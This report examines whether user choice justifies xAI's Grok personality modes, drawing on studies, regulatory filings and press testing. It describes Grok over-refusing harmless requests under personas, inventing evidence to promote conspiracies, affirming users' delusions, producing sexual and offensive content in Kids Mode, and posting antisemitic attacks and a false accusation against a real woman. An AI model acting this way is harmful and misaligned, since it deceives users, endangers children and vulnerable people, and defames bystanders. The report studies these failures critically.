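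SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible legal losses as of December 2025, according to the WIRED article *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026). The reserve relates in part to complaints that Grok created sexualised images, and none of it is known to concern the Unhinged voice. SpaceX did not yet own xAI in December, but it restated its earlier accounts to include the company, which probably explains why the reserve covers complaints about Grok.

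The official inquiries that SpaceX describes alongside the warning are mostly about sexualised images and personal data. The inquiry closest to the personality modes is from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which is asking how xAI and other companies have evaluated the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

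## What have critics objected to, and does user choice answer them?

Critics have objected to Grok's insults, false claims, treatment of people in distress and availability to children. User choice is a much better defence against some of these objections than others. It is a good defence if the user knowingly picked the mode, was an adult able to judge what it would say, and was the only person affected.

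### Insults for a consenting adult

The user-choice defence works best against the complaint that Unhinged is abusive. An adult who picks the mode at home for their own amusement meets all three conditions, and xAI's reply that users direct the interaction is about right in this case.

But someone who agrees to insults has not agreed to everything else that a persona might change. No known controlled study has tested Grok's own personality modes, so the evidence comes from personas that researchers wrote themselves, mostly for other companies' models. *Persistent Personas* (2025), a study of role-playing in long conversations, found that models with a persona were at first more likely to go along with harmful requests than models without one, though this difference faded as the conversations went on. Models with a persona also refused more harmless requests.

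Reani, Zhang and Tian ran the closest experiment to Unhinged in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026). They told DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to be cynical and sarcastic while still giving some help. Each model answered the same 100 scripts of 100 user messages, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Another language model, calibrated against human ratings, scored the replies on 7-point scales. In the first third of the conversations, the sarcastic replies scored 1.9 to 2.8 points higher for perceived harm than the same model's ordinary replies, and 3.0 to 4.1 points higher for provoking negative emotions.

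A user who picks sarcasm is asking for roughly that. The conversations involved no real users, so the scores measure how unpleasant the replies looked, not whether they hurt anyone.

DeepSeek and GPT lost most of their sarcasm by the hundredth message, while Gemini kept nearly all of its sarcasm. On average, the replies moved back towards the models' normal style by 1.55 points in finance, medicine and mental health, but by only 0.67 in entertainment. Ideally, Unhinged would also soften more when the subject is serious. Someone who picked it for fun may mention a bereavement half an hour later, and their consent to the jokes doesn't really cover that. xAI is not known to have said whether Unhinged softens in this way.

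### Conspiracy theories and accuracy

A personality told to argue for conspiracy theories changes what Grok claims as well as how it sounds. Vice found a hint of this in Fun mode in 2023, and the exposed prompt for the Conspiracy personality explicitly told Grok to be persuasive.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that such instructions can change people's minds. They ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it in text with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The fourth experiment used four models, including Grok 4. The researchers left the companies' safeguards in place but told the models they could invent evidence.

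| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

Grok was not unusually persuasive, though it relied on falsehoods about twice as much as Claude did. When told to argue against the theories, Grok lowered belief in them by 18.5 points, so whether it raised or lowered belief depended on the instruction. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to mislead and argued against the theory, which suggests that a company can build a model that won't mislead people when told to.

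The 20.9 points are not an estimate of the effect of Grok's Conspiracy personality. Participants learned only afterwards that the chatbot had misled them, whereas someone who taps "Conspiracy" knows the theme and may treat it as comedy. People who pick it may also be more drawn to conspiracy theories than the participants were, and xAI's prompt is not known to explicitly permit invented evidence.

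Users still can't tell from a mode's name which claims are false, and being an adult may not help them much. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies slightly higher than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). Their trust in AI also rose more after the misleading conversations.

It is less clear how far the effects spread to other people. After talking to Grok, the share of participants willing to post in support of the theory rose by 8.5 percentage points, but a change that large would occur by chance about 6 times in 100. Users can also affect others without posting. Common Sense Media describes Grok answering a tester about vaccines with a theory involving Saturn, the pineal gland and government deception. A parent who came to believe something like that might act on it when deciding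 whether to vaccinate a child, who never picked a mode.

xAI could keep the character and still reduce the risk quite cheaply. With GPT-4o, an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the average rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. A correction after the misleading conversation was even more effective, and left participants believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. If xAI added a short correction when users leave Conspiracy, it would spoil the joke a little, but it seems well worth it. xAI is not known to have answered criticism of this prompt, beyond the general warning in its terms that Grok may be wrong.

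### The therapist, the doctor and people in distress

xAI does warn users about its therapist. According to *Grok cant decide if its therapist companion is a therapist or not* (2025), a visible disclaimer says that Grok is "not a therapist", advises people to seek professional help and asks them not to share identifying information. But the hidden prompt tells the model that it is a therapist. A user who reads the disclaimer has made an informed choice at the start, though an hour of calm, professional-sounding conversation may well outweigh it.

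The therapist's gentle manner may make errors more likely. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to give warmer answers, then tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, medical questions and disinformation. The warm versions were wrong 7.43 percentage points more often on average than the originals, and 11.9 points more often when the user's message expressed sadness. They were also more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs.

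When the researchers trained two of the models to be cold instead, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Unhinged could therefore pose less risk to accuracy than Therapist, although "cold" in this study meant direct and emotionally neutral rather than rude. When the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt, which is how xAI makes its personalities, errors rose again, but by less and not as consistently.

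Telling Grok "Doc" that it is a genius doctor probably doesn't improve its medical advice either. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested twelve persona prompts on six models. Expert personas improved open-ended answers in five of eight categories, but every version lowered scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with the shortest lowering them least. This may be because personas shift the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. If the same is true of Grok "Doc", its medical answers may sound better but be right less often.

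User choice is a particularly weak defence when the user is losing touch with reality, because the illness affects the judgement needed to choose. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes how researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested chatbots with an invented user who had symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user. Similarly, when a Common Sense Media tester described hearing voices, Grok responded with a theory about government surveillance through "smart drywall".

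In *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, Grok 4.20 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on all four measures of delusional behaviour. Grok's scores ranged from 62 to 85 and Claude's from 12 to 52. Some Gemini models scored close to Grok.

None of these results is known to come from the Therapist personality, so they are better evidence that Grok in general handles such users badly. If it does, picking a different personality may not protect them. Apart from the disclaimer, xAI has no known response to this criticism.

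### Children and Kids Mode

The most detailed criticism of Grok's modes is about children. Common Sense Media set up test accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried the iPhone app, the website and the @grok account on X, with free and paid plans. Its testers used several personalities, including Conspiracy, with Kids Mode on and off, and did not use sophisticated tricks to get around Grok's safeguards.

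In the app, teenagers who gave their real age got the default chat, two children's voice modes and Good Rudi, the family-friendly red panda. Those who paid also got image generation. They were not offered Unhinged or Conspiracy. This is a real safeguard, but teenagers could avoid it by giving an adult's birthdate or by using the website, which did not ask for their age and gave them access to everything. Grok did not adjust when testers mentioned school, teachers or parents.

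Kids Mode is also a choice, presumably often a parent's, but Grok did not reliably follow it. Grok told a joke about obese people when asked for one from a 14-year-old's account in Kids Mode. On another occasion it described sexual assault as "regret sex". In long conversations, Good Rudi began to answer in the voices of the adult companions, with explicit sexual content. This weakens xAI's argument more than teenagers lying about their age does, because a family could choose the safe setting and still get unsafe responses.

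In a press release by Common Sense Media (2026), Robbie Torney, who leads its AI assessments, called Grok "among the worst we've seen". But the full assessment gives examples rather than failure rates, so it is hard to know how often a typical teenager would run into such failures. It also doesn't always name the personality behind an example, which matters because the vaccine theory would be alarming from the default chatbot but unsurprising from the Conspiracy personality. The failures in Kids Mode are stronger evidence, because a child-safe setting should never produce them.

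xAI is not known to have replied to the findings about Kids Mode or the personalities. On a separate finding, that Grok made sexualised images of real people, Common Sense Media reports that X and xAI blamed user requests and "adversarial hacking". User choice is no answer to that objection, because the people in the pictures had not chosen anything. Two Democratic attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies over such images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

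### Complaints from both sides

Some users think Grok is too restricted. *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’* (Novak, 2026) published complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission that Gizmodo obtained through a freedom of information request. The agency said it had 873 complaints that mention Grok, and released 153 of them.

One person in Texas wanted to make explicit deepfakes with "everything completely uncensored". A fiction writer in New Jersey complained that Grok refused to write kidnapping scenes and lectured users on morality. Others objected to what Grok did produce, including racial bias and, in one case, disturbing images the user said they had not requested. Many complaints were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription.

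Gizmodo could not verify these individual reports, and people who write to a regulator are not typical users. Still, the reports make it plausible that no single default would satisfy everyone, which is a reason to offer modes.

A user in South Carolina complained that the setting for customising Grok's tone and behaviour did nothing, citing a reply from Grok that said it ignored the instructions. The reply is weak evidence, because chatbots often describe their own workings wrongly. But if the setting was broken, xAI was advertising a choice that users did not have. xAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions before publication.

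### The posts about Hitler in July 2025

The best-known scandal about Grok's behaviour did not involve a personality mode. In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on X. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with Jewish people, it named Hitler.

Grok also tagged an X account that it claimed belonged to a woman in a screenshot. It accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods and made antisemitic remarks about the surname on the account. NPR found that the account appeared unrelated to the woman.

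User choice is no defence here, because nobody had picked a mode, anyone on X could read the posts, and some contained attacks on people who were not part of the conversation. Some neo-Nazi accounts did goad Grok into worse answers, so part of the output was what those users wanted, but the people it insulted had no say.

xAI did not reply to NPR. Grok's official account said the company was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". xAI also deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims. The company later blamed an update that had restored instructions to be "maximally based" and to mirror users' tone.

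By that account, the fault lay in instructions that applied to Grok's replies on X in general. The episode is therefore evidence about Grok's default behaviour rather than about Unhinged, which users select and which has its own prompt. The posts would probably have appeared even if xAI had deleted Unhinged in June. The posts also don't show that Unhinged would praise Hitler, though its prompt is not cautious.

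The episode does show how risky edgy instructions can be outside an opt-in setting. The instruction about politically incorrect claims required them to be "well substantiated", which looked sensible but did not prevent the posts. The instruction to mirror users' tone seems harmless when a user is friendly, but it pushes Grok's replies towards extremism when an extremist writes to it, and everyone on X can see those replies. Someone using Unhinged in a private conversation can switch to another voice, whereas X's users had to wait for xAI to remove the new instructions.
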